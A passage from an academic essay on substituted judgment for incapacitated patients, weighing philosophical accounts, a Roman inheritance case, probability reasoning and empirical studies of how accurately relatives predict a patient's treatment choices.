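Suppose there is a definite answer, and Anna would have accepted dialysis. The usual argument for why this should bind her sister is that following the answer extends Anna's autonomy into a period when she can't exercise it. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, test this argument by listing the reasons for letting people make their own choices and asking which apply to a choice nobody made.

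Most of the reasons clearly don't apply to Anna. People like being in charge of their lives, but Anna is unconscious and feels nothing. Children learn to make decisions by making them, but Anna learns nothing from her sister's decision. Being responsible for one's choices may be good, but Anna isn't responsible for her sister's decision. The philosopher Stephen Darwall says we must respect people's choices because, as free and rational agents, they have the authority to demand it, but Anna can't demand anything at present.

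Another reason is that people usually know best what is good for them. That is a good reason to ask Anna, but her sister can't. She can only estimate what a well-informed Anna would say, which may be no easier than estimating directly what would be good for Anna.

The reason hardest to dismiss is that deciding for oneself may be valuable in itself. Broström and Johansson doubt that following a hypothetical choice has even some of this value, because a small change can destroy a value altogether, as when someone sings almost in tune. They also point out that if Anna were awake and competent, and a doctor started dialysis without asking her after correctly predicting that she would agree, he would have wronged her. We would call this paternalism, not a weaker form of respect for her autonomy.

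They present their argument as shifting the burden of proof to those who think hypothetical choices get their authority from autonomy. It doesn't show that these choices have no authority. The comparison with the awake patient does show that an accurate prediction is different from consent, but it isn't quite fair, because part of what that doctor did wrong was not asking when he could have.

This challenge is more basic than the familiar complaint that proxies can't know the answer. Torke, Alexander and Lantos, in *Substituted judgment* (2008), dismiss the practice as "complicated guesswork". Better guessing would answer that complaint, but it would not explain why the sister should follow a correct guess. A later section covers how well proxies guess.

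Broström and Johansson suggest other reasons to ask what Anna would choose. Asking may help to find what is good for her, because it stops her sister from relying on her own tastes or on what most people want. It may also be a way of honouring Anna, as when we choose a hymn that a dead friend would have liked, without thinking that this gives him control over his funeral. Or perhaps part of a close relationship is continuing to treat someone as a person with a say after she loses consciousness.

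In his thesis, Broström develops the idea that substituted judgments express respect. On this view, a proxy who didn't care whether she was right would not be respectful, but an honest mistake is not harmful in itself. That is plausible for the hymn but much harder to accept for dialysis, where an honest mistake could end the life of a woman who would have wanted to go on living. Anna has a great deal to lose, so her sister has a strong reason to aim for accuracy, even if that reason has nothing to do with autonomy.

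### From choices to values

Phillips and Wendler, in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, agree that if an unconscious patient left no instruction, no one can respect her liberty, meaning her freedom to make decisions without interference. But they think autonomy also includes planning one's life and having it follow that plan, and others can still help with this. They therefore propose the endorsed life approach, under which the proxy chooses the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself. What the patient would have decided serves only as evidence of which option that is, though it is useful evidence because people usually choose in line with their values.

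Their main example is a patient who avoided needles and now needs intravenous antibiotics. She would have refused them if she had been awake. If she avoided needles because her religion forbids invasive procedures, her proxy has a strong reason to refuse too. But if she had a phobia that she regretted and thought baseless, refusing the antibiotics because of it would not show her respect.

Under this approach, Anna's sister would want to know why Anna refused ventilation. Anna may have believed that a life attached to a machine was not worth having, which would count against dialysis too. Or she may have panicked at the thought of a tube in her throat and been embarrassed by her panic, in which case the refusal would count for little. The sister would also consider how much Anna cared about how her life affected others. If Anna valued being there for her nephew, his interests matter because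 they were part of the life she wanted.

The approach mostly answers the objection about moods and moments, but values change too, so the proxy still has to decide which ones to use. Phillips and Wendler answer that the proxy should use the values the patient held when she was last competent and ignore any she had given up. This is easier to defend than relying on the patient's last competent mood, because values are usually more stable. Phillips and Wendler also accept that several options may fit the patient's values equally well. If Anna's independence and her nephew gave her equally strong reasons for opposite choices, there is no single right answer that her sister has failed to find.

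The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser and the philosopher Ho Mun Chan doubt that any of this is new. Dresser thinks families and doctors will respond to much the same concerns whichever interpretation prevails. Phillips and Wendler reply in *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making* (2015) that the standard is meant to respect the patient's values, and that replicating her decision does not always do so. Dresser is probably right about most cases, but the interpretation matters when a patient would have made a mistake that she herself recognised as one, and when her values leave more than one option open.

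Andersson and colleagues propose another target in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account* (2018). A disposition is a tendency that something has even when nothing triggers it. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because of how it is made, even if nobody has ever dropped it. Similarly, Anna may have had a settled tendency to refuse treatments that would tie her to a hospital, even if no one ever offered her one. If so, the claim that she would have refused dialysis is true of the real Anna as she was before her illness, rather than of an imaginary Anna. Her sister would look for a pattern in how Anna chose when her health and her freedom conflicted, such as whether she skipped check-ups to go travelling or gave up a treatment because it took too many afternoons.

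A dispositional account answers the complaint that hypothetical choices are fictions well. It does less to resolve indeterminacy, because dispositions depend on triggers. Anna may have been disposed to accept dialysis if offered a month's trial and to refuse it if told it was for life. Both dispositions would be real, but her sister would still need to know which way of asking counts. Phobias are dispositions too, so her sister would also need to distinguish the tendencies Anna endorsed from those she regretted.

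According to Moore and colleagues' summary of his 2025 article, *Substituted Judgment and The Paradigm Case Mistake*, the philosopher Daniel Brudney questions how much weight to give what a patient would have chosen, even when that is clear. One patient might be a devout, longtime Jehovah's Witness, and another a recent convert who isn't especially devout and has already belonged to several other faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion if they could speak. On the usual understanding of substituted judgment, that settles the matter equally for both. Brudney thinks this treats every patient like the devout one, who is the paradigm case.

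The devout man's answer carries weight, according to Brudney, because it is authentic. Brudney measures authenticity on four axes, which are roughly how well the patient's values held together over time, how well they fitted one another at any one time, how far he affirmed them on reflection, and how committed he was to them. The hypothetical answer comes close to settling the matter for a patient who scores high on all four, but it may count for little for one who scores low, and other considerations can then outweigh it.

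So Anna's sister would need to ask whether Anna's love of independence would have led her to refuse. She would also need to ask whether Anna had cared about independence all her life or only since her divorce, whether it fit with the rest of what she wanted, whether she had thought about it, and whether she had given anything up for it.

While awake, the recent convert has as much right as the devout man to refuse blood, because a patient's refusal has authority as his own decision, however shallow his reasons. If he falls unconscious without having made that decision, the authority for refusing has to come from somewhere else, and a value he barely held is a weak source. If he had put his refusal in writing, there would be an instruction to follow and his devotion would not matter. It may seem unfair that his view loses weight when he falls unconscious, but the greater risk is that a proxy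 or doctor who dislikes the likely answer will be quick to find the patient's values shallow.

Brudney had earlier argued that substituted judgment should continue the life the patient actually led. Phillips and Wendler objected with the case of a man who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, grew angry and ignored their interests, which he always regretted. Continuing his life as he led it would mean ignoring their interests again. The axis of reflective affirmation seems to bring Brudney closer to Phillips and Wendler, since this man did not affirm his anger. Brudney still differs from them in letting the weight of a patient's values vary so much between patients.

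### What Anna's sister can still infer

If Anna's answer would have depended on how someone asked her, her sister can't discover whether Anna would have said yes, but she may still be able to rule some choices out. She might be sure, for example, that Anna would never have wanted lifelong dialysis if she were going to remain unconscious, however anyone put the question. Broström and Johansson suggest that avoiding a decision the patient would never have made may matter more than finding the exact one she would have made. A proxy can still often achieve this more modest aim when there is no fact about exactly what the patient would have chosen.

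Even if Anna's sister doesn't know whether Anna would have accepted any dialysis, she may know that Anna would have minded a month's trial much less than an open-ended commitment. Anna's independence and her nephew both mattered to her, so her sister should weigh both, even if Anna never decided how to trade them off. The next section discusses what her sister can infer from Anna's refusal of ventilation. That refusal, too, will more often give her sister a reason to weigh than settle the decision.

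Suppose Anna's sister thinks there is a 60% chance that Anna would have accepted. If Anna had a settled view, the 60% reflects only what her sister doesn't know, and finding a letter from Anna could move it almost to zero or to 100%. If Anna had no settled view, the 60% can at best describe how often she would have accepted across the reasonable ways of asking her, and it might stay near 60% however long her sister kept looking for evidence. If a month's trial and no dialysis at all are both still acceptable after that search, her sister can stop trying to work out which Anna would have picked.

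## What can be inferred from preferences the principal did express?

In 93 BC two of the most famous lawyers in Rome argued over a dead man's will. The man had hoped for a son. His will said, roughly, that any son he had should be his heir, and that if the son died before coming of age, Manius Curius should be his heir instead. He never had a son. Curius claimed the estate, and so did Marcus Coponius, the dead man's nearest relative in the male line, who would get the estate if nobody could inherit under the will. *Causa Curiana* (Jakab, 2022) treats this trial as the origin of the European dispute over whether the words or the intention of a legal document should prevail.

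Quintus Mucius Scaevola, who spoke for Coponius, relied on the text. The will made Curius heir if a son died young, and Scaevola argued that a son who was never born could not have died. According to Cicero's *Brutus, a History of Famous Orators*, Scaevola explained how the testator would have worded the will if he had wanted Curius to inherit even when no son was born. He also warned that if courts set aside written words in favour of conjectures about intention, clever advocates could interpret the wills of uneducated people however they liked.

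Lucius Licinius Crassus, arguing for Curius, suggested that Scaevola had built a large case on one small point. He argued that the testator plainly wanted Curius to have the estate if there was no son to take it, whether because the son had died or because there had never been one. He added that most people would have written the clause in much the same way, and that if only Scaevola's wording would do, nobody could leave a legacy without consulting him. The court found for Curius.

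In *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), a Roman textbook on rhetoric, Quintilian treats the testator's intention as beyond doubt, even though the will doesn't state it. The will doesn't cover the case where the testator dies childless, but it shows that he preferred Curius to his relatives in a very similar situation. This is an adjacent preference, meaning a known preference about a related matter that we can use as evidence about the one the instructions don't cover. To resist the inference, we would have to suppose that the testator wanted Curius to have the estate if his son died at twelve, but wanted Coponius to have it if he never had a son. We could invent a reason for that, such as thanking Curius for helping to bring up the boy, but Scaevola offers no such reason in Cicero's account. His arguments about form and public consequences may be good reasons for a court to be strict,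 but they aren't evidence about what this testator wanted.

Crassus's victory is weaker evidence than his argument because, as Galeotti reports in *Oltre le parole*, scholars still disagree over whether he won on the law or through his skill as a speaker. One of them thought he was lucky to plead before a large panel rather than a single judge with legal advisers. Crassus also claimed that existing practice supported him. Galeotti doubts this because, some two and a half centuries later, the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus still felt the need to rule that a substitute whom a father names for one of the two cases should inherit in both. *Reading a Dead Man's Mind* (2016) concludes that Roman jurists never developed a general theory of the testator's intention.

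### Could she have written it down?

Scaevola argued that the testator could have added the missing words, and this is his most useful point for a proxy. An anonymous Roman handbook of about 80 BC, which Galeotti quotes at length, taught advocates to argue this point both ways. An advocate who defends the text should ask what would have stopped the writer from adding the words. His opponent should praise the writer's brevity and say that the writer left out what any reader would understand.

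Which advocate is right depends on how often people write such things down. *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke* examined the directives of 35 patients. Nineteen had refused mechanical ventilation, but only one had refused haemodialysis. So Anna's directive, which refuses ventilation and doesn't mention dialysis, is typical. If nearly everyone listed dialysis, her omission would suggest that she was willing to have it. Since few people do, her sister should look at what Anna did write.

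Aristotle had already described how an interpreter should fill a gap in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that laws have to be general, although no general statement about human conduct is right in every case. When a law handles a case badly, the interpreter should make good the deficiency "just as the lawgiver himself would do if he were present". Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawgiver, because human affairs are so varied that some gaps are unavoidable. He is mostly thinking of rules that cover too much, whereas the Roman will and Anna's directive cover too little, but in both cases the interpreter should supply the author's answer rather than his own.

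Aristotle compares this kind of judgement to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of each stone. But a ruler that bends to fit every stone can't show that one is crooked. Similarly, a proxy who reinterprets Anna's values to fit each new decision will never notice having misread them.

### Four routes to the silent case

A preference the principal expressed sometimes also applies to a more extreme case that the instructions don't mention. If Anna refused a month on a ventilator because of the burden, she would presumably refuse a year as well. This inference requires that the unmentioned case involve more of the same thing the principal objected to, and that there be no new consideration in its favour.

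The inference also works in only one direction, which is easy to get wrong. Refusing a light burden implies refusing a heavier one, and accepting a heavy burden implies accepting a lighter one, but refusing a heavy burden implies nothing about a lighter one. If Anna refused a ventilator and saw dialysis as the lighter burden, her sister can't infer from that refusal that she would refuse dialysis too.

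Many people accept dialysis but refuse mechanical ventilation. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Preferences of People Receiving Dialysis* reports on 876 people on dialysis, of whom 568 said they would want ventilation. The other 308, about 35%, had accepted dialysis but did not say they wanted ventilation. The survey could not include people who had refused dialysis and died, so it can't show how often people refuse both. It does show that Anna could refuse ventilation and still accept dialysis. It also isn't obvious which treatment is the heavier burden. Someone who lives for travel may mind dialysis several times a week for life more than two months on a ventilator.

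Crassus argued from a purpose common to both cases. The testator named Curius so that someone he chose would inherit if no son grew up to take the estate, and that purpose applies equally if no son is ever born. A proxy can reason this way only if it knows what the instruction was for, the same purpose is at stake in the silent case, and the principal has no other purpose there that outweighs it.

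A principal's purpose can be clear and still not cover the new case. Galeotti analyses a variant from Cicero's early textbook on rhetoric, in which a boy inherits from his father and then dies before coming of age. The father's substitute heirs claim everything the boy owned, including property that had come to him from other people. The boy's relatives reply that the father made a will only for his own property. Their reply is reasonable, because a man who chooses who will have his farm hasn't shown who should have what an aunt gave his son. Similarly, Anna may have refused long-term ventilation so that she wouldn't spend the rest of her life in a hospital bed. If dialysis would let her go home, it doesn't conflict with that purpose.

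A proxy can also reason by analogy without being able to state a rule that covers both cases. Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, describes Frieda, a 32-year-old who suffers a brain injury when a vehicle hits her bicycle. Two months later, she shows no sign of awareness in bedside examinations. Her husband believes that she wouldn't want to live with a severe disability, because of how she felt about the long period of disability before her grandmother's death.

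An analogy works if the two cases are alike in the ways that mattered to the principal. Here the differences are large. The grandmother's disability ended in death. Frieda is young, and a recording of her brain shows a response to her name that has been a sign of later recovery in other patients. Her parents and sister think she could have an acceptable life even with a severe disability. If the disability itself upset Frieda, her husband's analogy is good. If she was upset by watching a decline that could only end in death, her own situation lacks that feature. We can't tell which it was from her remarks as her family remember them.

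Finally, a proxy may infer an answer from a general value. For example, a proxy might reason that Anna would refuse intensive treatment because it is uncomfortable and she cared more about comfort than about living as long as possible. This inference works only if she held that value for circumstances like these, the treatment actually conflicts with it, and nothing else she valued outweighs it.

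Wong, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, surveyed 933 dialysis patients in and around Seattle and Nashville. They asked each patient to imagine being very sick and unable to speak, and to choose between care that prolonged life and care that relieved pain and discomfort. The most common answer was comfort, chosen by 452 patients. An estimated 52.0% of those patients would still want mechanical ventilation and 78.0% would want resuscitation, compared with 77.9% and 93.9% of the patients who preferred longer life or were unsure. Patients who chose comfort were therefore less likely to want either treatment, but a proxy who inferred from that choice that a patient would refuse ventilation would have been wrong about half the time.

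These patients weren't necessarily inconsistent. The question about comfort concerned a future in which they were very sick, while the questions about ventilation and resuscitation concerned what they would choose at the time of the survey. Someone can want a ventilator this year and still want comfort at the end of life. A proxy therefore needs to know when a value was meant to apply, which she can't learn from a slogan such as "comfort first".

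Many directives state preferences only in general terms. Most of the 35 documents in *Advance directives from haematology departments* refused "excessive or futile" treatment, in varying words, without saying what that meant. A few named specific treatments, such as transfusions or artificial feeding. If Anna had refused "excessive" treatment, her sister couldn't infer a refusal of dialysis without knowing whether Anna considered dialysis excessive.

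### Why Anna refused ventilation

All four routes depend on the principal's reason for her preference. That reason determines which burdens belong on one scale, what purpose the instruction served, which similarities count in an analogy, and which value her preference reflected. It therefore determines how far her preference can be extended to cases she didn't address.

If Anna refused long-term ventilation because she dreaded depending on a machine, her refusal counts against dialysis too. But she would have written the same sentence if she had instead dreaded lying awake with a tube in her throat, unable to speak. In that case, her refusal would give her sister little reason to turn dialysis down, because Anna could talk throughout a session.

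She may also have been thinking about the state she would be in, and hardly about the machine. In *Advance directives for medical care*, outpatients said which life-sustaining treatments they would want in four situations. They refused treatment 57% of the time for a coma with a chance of recovery, 79% for dementia, 85% for a persistent vegetative state, and 87% for dementia with a terminal illness. Within each situation, refusals differed little from one treatment to another, although the treatments varied widely.

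If Anna thought this way, her refusal of ventilation also covers dialysis if she has no prospect of recovery, but is little evidence about dialysis if her prospects are good. The words "long-term" in her directive fit this reading, since people who stay on a ventilator for months are often not getting better. Her sister would then learn more from the doctors' prognosis than from thinking further about machines. But a group may refuse two treatments equally often even though some members refuse only one and others refuse only the other. The survey of people on dialysis shows that many individuals do distinguish between treatments.

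Anna's sister might learn the reason from the doctor who helped with the directive. The date may also help. If Anna signed a week after visiting a friend who could communicate only by blinking, she is more likely to have refused the ventilator because she feared losing her voice. If she seems to have had several reasons, her sister can imagine removing them one at a time and consider whether Anna would still have refused. For example, if Anna would have kept the refusal even after being told she could talk on the ventilator, then losing her voice wasn't her only objection.

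### What the reason is worth in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose Anna's sister knows that Anna refused ventilation, but not why, and puts the probability that Anna would refuse dialysis at 0.40. Anna's doctor then tells her that Anna refused ventilation because she dreaded depending on machines.

The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Say that people who would refuse dialysis are three times as likely to have had this reason as people who would accept it. The ratio is then 3. To use it, the sister converts her probability into odds and multiplies:

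odds before = 0.40 : 0.60 = 2 : 3

odds after = (2 × 3) : 3 = 6 : 3 = 2 : 1

probability after = 2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The same calculation is easier to follow with people. Imagine 100 women who, like Anna, refused long-term ventilation. Forty of them would refuse dialysis and 60 would accept it. Dread of machines was the reason 24 of the 40 refusers (60%) and 12 of the 60 accepters (20%) had turned down ventilation. So of the 36 women who shared Anna's reason, 24, or two in three, would refuse dialysis.

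Now suppose the doctor says that Anna feared being unable to speak. If 30% of the refusers and 30% of the accepters had that reason, the ratio is 1. Then 12 refusers and 18 accepters share Anna's reason, and the probability of refusal is still 0.40. A ratio of 1.2 would raise it only to 0.44. The sister has learned something about Anna, but it gives her little or no help with the question of dialysis.

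The ratio can also be less than 1. Perhaps Anna feared losing her voice because she wanted to go on talking to her nephew, in which case she may be keener than most to stay alive. With a ratio of 0.5, the odds fall to 1:3 and the probability of refusal to 0.25. So if the sister treats every detail about the refusal of ventilation as a further sign that Anna would refuse dialysis, she will sometimes raise her estimate when she should lower it. She also shouldn't count the refusal again when she learns the reason for it, because her starting figure already includes it.

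Surveys give an idea of how much likelihood ratios vary. In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Preferences of People Receiving Dialysis*, 125 of the 308 people who didn't say they wanted ventilation had refused resuscitation (41%), compared with 13 of the 568 who wanted ventilation (2%). A refusal of resuscitation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 18 as evidence that someone doesn't want ventilation. That would raise the probability that they don't want it from 0.40 to 0.92.

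A preference for comfort is much weaker evidence that a patient wouldn't want ventilation. Wong and colleagues' estimates imply that roughly two thirds of the patients who wouldn't want ventilation valued comfort most, compared with nearly two fifths of those who would want it. The ratio is only about 1.7, which would raise a probability of 0.40 to a little over one half. A specific choice about a related treatment was thus far more informative than a broad statement of values. Resuscitation and ventilation are unusually closely related, though, since patients often need both in the same emergency. Neither survey has a comparable count for Anna's case, because everyone in them had already accepted dialysis. Her sister has to judge the ratio of 3 for herself, and she should check whether she would act differently if it were 2, which gives a probability of 0.57, or 4, which gives 0.73.

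A probability of 0.67 still leaves one chance in three that Anna would have accepted. Her sister may also have other evidence, some of which may suggest that Anna would have accepted.

### Can a proxy reach any answer she likes?

The calculation assumed that "dependence on machines" correctly described Anna's reason. Her sister could have explained the same refusal by saying that Anna didn't want a tube in her throat, didn't want to depend on machines, didn't want to depend on anything or anyone, or wanted to live on her own terms. The first description leaves dialysis open, the next two count against it, and the last is compatible with either answer. If the sister can choose how generally to describe Anna's values, she can apparently also choose the answer and report it as Anna's.

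Scaevola feared something like this when he warned against leaving wills to artful interpreters. Cicero unintentionally gives him some support by saying that an ordinary listener would have thought Scaevola's speech as complete as a speech could be, then despised himself for thinking so after hearing Crassus. An audience that changes its mind so easily isn't a reliable test of what a testator wanted. Finding an account of Anna's character convincing isn't a reliable test either, particularly for the person who came up with the account.

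The likelihood ratio answers part of the objection. Very general descriptions are weak evidence because they fit almost everyone. Nearly all the women who would accept dialysis want to live on their own terms, and so do nearly all the women who would refuse it. The description therefore has a ratio close to 1, and Anna's sister can't use it to raise or lower her estimate, even if it describes Anna well.

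The descriptions in the middle have some force but may point in different directions. The sister should prefer the narrowest reason that explains several of Anna's known choices. Suppose that, besides refusing ventilation, Anna once gave up a well-paid job because it meant being on call through a phone she could never switch off. Suppose also that after breaking her leg she turned down a stairlift and slept on the sofa for two months. A horror of throat tubes explains only one of these choices. A dislike of relying on other people doesn't explain refusing the stairlift well, since she could have worked it herself. A dislike of being tied to a device explains all three. "She valued her freedom" does too, but it would have explained the opposite choices almost as easily, since she might have accepted the stairlift for the freedom to go upstairs.

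The reason has to be more than a restatement of the instruction. Otherwise the preference for narrowness would always favour Scaevola, whose reading of the will was the narrowest available. "She objects to ventilators" is narrow, but it doesn't explain why Anna objects, so her sister can't infer anything from it about another treatment. Crassus could explain why a man in the testator's position would have written the clause, but Scaevola, as Cicero reports his argument, didn't explain why anyone would want the estate to go to Curius after a son's death and to Coponius if no son was born. So one clause can support a confident inference if only one sensible reason for it comes to mind. Anna's refusal has at least three, and her sister needs to know more of Anna's choices to tell which applies.

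The sister may still have chosen a pattern that merely happens to fit, since with enough ingenuity she could always find one in three choices. She should check the reason against choices that she didn't use to find it. Suppose their brother remembers that a doctor once prescribed Anna a breathing machine with a mask that she had to wear all night. If Anna gave it back within a week and said that she wouldn't be plugged in like a telephone, the reason has passed a test that it could have failed. If she wore the mask for four years and took it on holiday, the explanation that she dislikes being tied to devices is probably wrong, or at least too broad, and the sister should move her estimate back towards 0.40.

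The check works better if she can't choose the evidence to suit herself. She could write down Anna's supposed reason first, then ask her brother for a list of Anna's medical and practical decisions before showing him what she wrote. One contrary choice wouldn't refute her theory, since people sometimes act out of character, but it should lower the ratio she assigns. A proxy who remembers few of Anna's choices can't check much, so she should use a ratio closer to 1 than her theory seems to justify.

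Even after every check, two reasons may still fit everything the family remembers about Anna's choices. She may have hated being tied to devices, or she may have hated being kept in one place. Both would count against regular sessions in a dialysis unit, so her sister needn't decide between them if that is the only kind of dialysis available. If the doctors think Anna could later have dialysis at home or with a portable machine, the right decision may depend on which reason was hers, and her sister can't work that out from the choices the family remembers.

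## How well do relatives, statistics and trained models predict a person's choice?

Anna's sister may reason carefully from Anna's past choices and still be wrong about what Anna would want. To measure how often relatives are wrong, researchers ask a patient whether she would want a certain treatment in an imagined illness, then ask the person who would decide for her to predict her answer. Critics have compared these studies to the *Newlywed Game*, an American television show in which spouses guess each other's answers.

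*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well proxies predict patients' choices. Proxies were right 68% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 72%. But Californians have told researchers that they expect their chosen proxy to match their own decisions in 87% to more than 90% of circumstances.

When most patients give the same answer, a coin's 50% accuracy is too low a baseline for judging the proxies' 68%. Suppose 70% of patients want a treatment and 70% of proxies predict that they do. Even if the predictions had nothing to do with the individual patients, they would match in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An accuracy of 68% is only about a quarter of the way from there to perfect prediction. A stranger who always guessed that the patient wanted treatment would be right 70% of the time, slightly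 more often than the proxies. The 70% figures are invented, but real answers can be almost as lopsided, as the dialysis patients' answers about ventilation were in the last section.

Accuracy also varies with the question. *Family decision making at end of life*, a review of 51 studies, found that accuracy was low to moderate overall, but higher in more extreme scenarios and when researchers forced a choice. Extreme scenarios are probably easier because patients agree about them more. The outpatients in the last section agreed far more about a persistent vegetative state than about a coma with a chance of recovery. Anna may recover, so her sister faces one of the harder questions.

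Whether a study forces proxies to choose matters because, if it doesn't, researchers must decide how to score "I'm not sure". Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, point out that a significant number of studies counted this answer as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, on the grounds that doctors treat by default unless someone refuses. Suppose 20 of 100 proxies are unsure, and 16 of their 20 patients want treatment. This scoring counts 16 correct predictions, although those proxies made none. If most of the 20 patients had refused, most of the same answers would have counted as errors. Johansson and Broström rightly call the practice confused. Doctors follow the default when nobody knows the patient's wishes, so it doesn't help establish what those wishes are.

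### Does it help to read the directive?

Anna's sister has read Anna's directive, which might make her more accurate than a relative with nothing in writing. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) reports a randomised trial of this idea with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen proxies, mostly spouses (62%) and children (29%). The proxies predicted the patients' wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. One group of proxies had no directive. The other four groups first read a directive the patient had completed, which either covered specific scenarios or described the patient's values. In two of these four groups, the proxies also discussed the directive with the patient.

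None of the four interventions significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. When patients had not written a directive before the study, discussion made them and their proxies feel that the proxies understood them better, and it made both more comfortable. So if Anna's sister says she is sure because she and Anna once talked it through, her certainty is weaker evidence than it seems.

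Anna's refusal of ventilation binds her doctors whether or not her sister could have predicted it, so the trial doesn't show that directives are useless. Its result matters more for dialysis, where her sister has to use the document to predict what Anna would choose. Longer conversations with a trained facilitator may work better than the ones in this trial. Two pilot studies of such conversations reported that proxies understood the patients' preferences better afterwards, and a study of adolescents with HIV and their families found closer agreement.

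### Predicting from oneself

One possible reason that proxies predict no better after reading a person's directive and talking to her about it is that they often answer a different question from the one they were asked. Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision-Making*, distinguish four perspectives that a proxy can take. Anna's sister can try to model what Anna would want (simulation), which is what substituted judgment requires. She can ask what she herself would want in Anna's place (projection), what would be best for Anna, whatever Anna would say (the benevolent perspective), or which outcome would suit her own life (the egocentric perspective).

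Tunney and Ziegler suggest that a proxy making a serious decision considers all four perspectives and gives each a weight. The weights depend on her intentions, the stakes, whether she will have to justify herself, how well she believes she knows the person, and how good she is at taking another's point of view. Suppose simulation (0.50) and self-interest (0.05) favour refusing dialysis, while projection (0.20) and benevolence (0.25) favour accepting it. Refusal wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If the sister then begins to doubt how well she knew Anna, and 0.15 of the weight moves from simulation to projection, acceptance wins by 0.60 to 0.40, although she has learned nothing about Anna that favours dialysis.

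With four perspectives and five influences on the weights, this model could fit almost any decision after the fact, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as a theory. It does explain why a correct prediction proves little about how the proxy reached it. For example, if Anna and her sister would both refuse dialysis, simulation and projection give the same answer.

To tell whether a proxy's prediction reflects her own wishes, researchers need to know what she would choose for herself. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin, 2001) reports two studies that collected this information. In one, 60 college students predicted a parent's wishes. In the other, proxies chosen by 361 elderly outpatients predicted the patients' wishes. The predictions were closer to the proxies' own wishes than to those of the parents or patients, and most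 errors came from proxies wrongly applying their own preferences. Yet proxies who predicted that the other person shared their wishes were right more often than those who predicted the opposite.

Predicting another person's choice from one's own can be less accurate than always guessing the majority's preference. Suppose 70% of a group prefer option A and 30% prefer B, and a member picked at random predicts that another member shares her preference. She is right if both prefer A (0.7² = 0.49) or both prefer B (0.3² = 0.09), which is 58% of the time. She would be right 42% of the time if she always predicted the opposite of her own preference, and 70% of the time if she always guessed A.

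Guessing the majority's preference is more accurate than projecting for any majority short of the whole group. If a share p of the group prefer A, and p is more than a half, then guessing A succeeds with probability p and projecting succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)². The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive unless p is 1. With a majority of 90%, guessing A is right 90% of the time and projecting is right 82% of the time.

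But the proxy may have no idea which option the majority prefers. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 70% prefer A and that 70% prefer B. Since she belongs to the group and prefers A herself, she should now think it 70% likely that the majority prefers A. That makes it 58% likely that the other person prefers A (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Her own preference is a sample of one, which is worth using when she has no other evidence but adds almost nothing once she has seen a survey of a thousand people.

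Sisters may agree more often than a random pair because they may share a religion, a childhood and the memory of how their mother died. Projection is right exactly as often as the two people agree, so if Anna and her sister would make the same choice in 80% of medical decisions, projecting would beat a majority guess that is right 70% of the time. The sister could roughly estimate how often they agree by listing decisions they both faced and counting the matches. She should be most careful if she knows that her own view is unusual, since the members who prefer B in the example above are right only 30% of the time when they project.

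### Do these studies test substituted judgment?

Many commentators conclude from the accuracy studies that proxies can't do what substituted judgment asks of them. Broström and Johansson (2009) reject this inference in *Surrogates have not been shown to make inaccurate substituted judgments*. As Broström summarises the argument in his thesis, substituted judgment refers to a decision that the patient would have made but didn't, so nobody can observe it and compare it with the proxy's prediction. He also holds, as described earlier, that the standard leaves the conditions of the imagined decision open and that we should make them somewhat favourable. The patient may not have been in such conditions when she answered the researcher. For all the studies show, proxies may be better at identifying the more considered decision she would have made in those conditions than at predicting what patients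 actually say.

A man might tell a researcher that he would refuse dialysis because he thinks it means living in hospital. His daughter predicts that he would accept it. The researcher counts her prediction as an error, but she may have correctly predicted what he would say once someone had explained dialysis to him. Broström thinks researchers have confused a preference about a hypothetical situation, which the man has now, with a hypothetical preference, which he would have if things were different.

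This shows that the 68% figure can't be read as a score for substituted judgment, but not that the true score is higher. Fagerlin's results make a higher score less likely. If proxies were predicting what patients would say on reflection, their predictions should lean towards better-informed answers. Instead they lean towards the proxies' own wishes, and there is no reason to suppose that a patient who thought harder would come to agree with whichever relative was deciding for him.

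*Empirical fallacies in the debate on substituted judgment* (2014) defends substituted judgment against three objections based on empirical research and concludes that none is a reason to abandon the standard. Even if proxies predicted patients' choices poorly, that would not settle whether they should aim at the choice the patient would make, though it would be a reason to help them.

### People like Anna

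If always guessing the majority's choice can do about as well as a relative, a more refined guess might do better. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) was an early argument for predicting a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the "patient preference predictor".

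*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how a statistical model could predict a patient's treatment choice. A large survey would record people's age, gender, religion, education and similar characteristics, along with their health, general values and relevant experiences. It would also ask which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. The model would then work out which characteristics go with which answers. When Anna became unconscious, her doctors would enter what they knew about her, and the model would return a probability that she would accept dialysis.

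Counting how people who resemble Anna would choose becomes less reliable as the number of characteristics grows. Eight yes-or-no characteristics divide a population into 256 groups, so a survey of 10,000 people would have about 39 in each if they were evenly spread. If 60% of the 39 people in Anna's group would accept dialysis, the true share among all such people could easily be anything from 45% to 75%. A statistical model avoids this problem by estimating the influence of each characteristic from the whole survey, but it has to assume, for instance, that religion influences the young in much the same way as the old.

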